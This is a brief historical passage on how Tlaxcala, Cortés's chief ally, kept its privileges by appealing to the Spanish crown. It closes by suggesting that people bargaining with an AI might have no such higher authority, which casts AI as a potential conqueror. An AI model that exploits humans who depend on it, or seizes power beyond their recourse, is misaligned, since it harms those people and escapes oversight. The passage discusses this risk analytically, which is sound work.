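Not all of Cortés's allies lost everything. Tlaxcala, the most important of them, had fought him before joining him. It kept its local government and some exemptions from Spanish demands for generations, although the Spanish gradually eroded these privileges. Tlaxcala could appeal to the Spanish crown, which had its own reasons to limit what the conquerors took. People who made a bargain with an AI might have no similar authority to appeal to.
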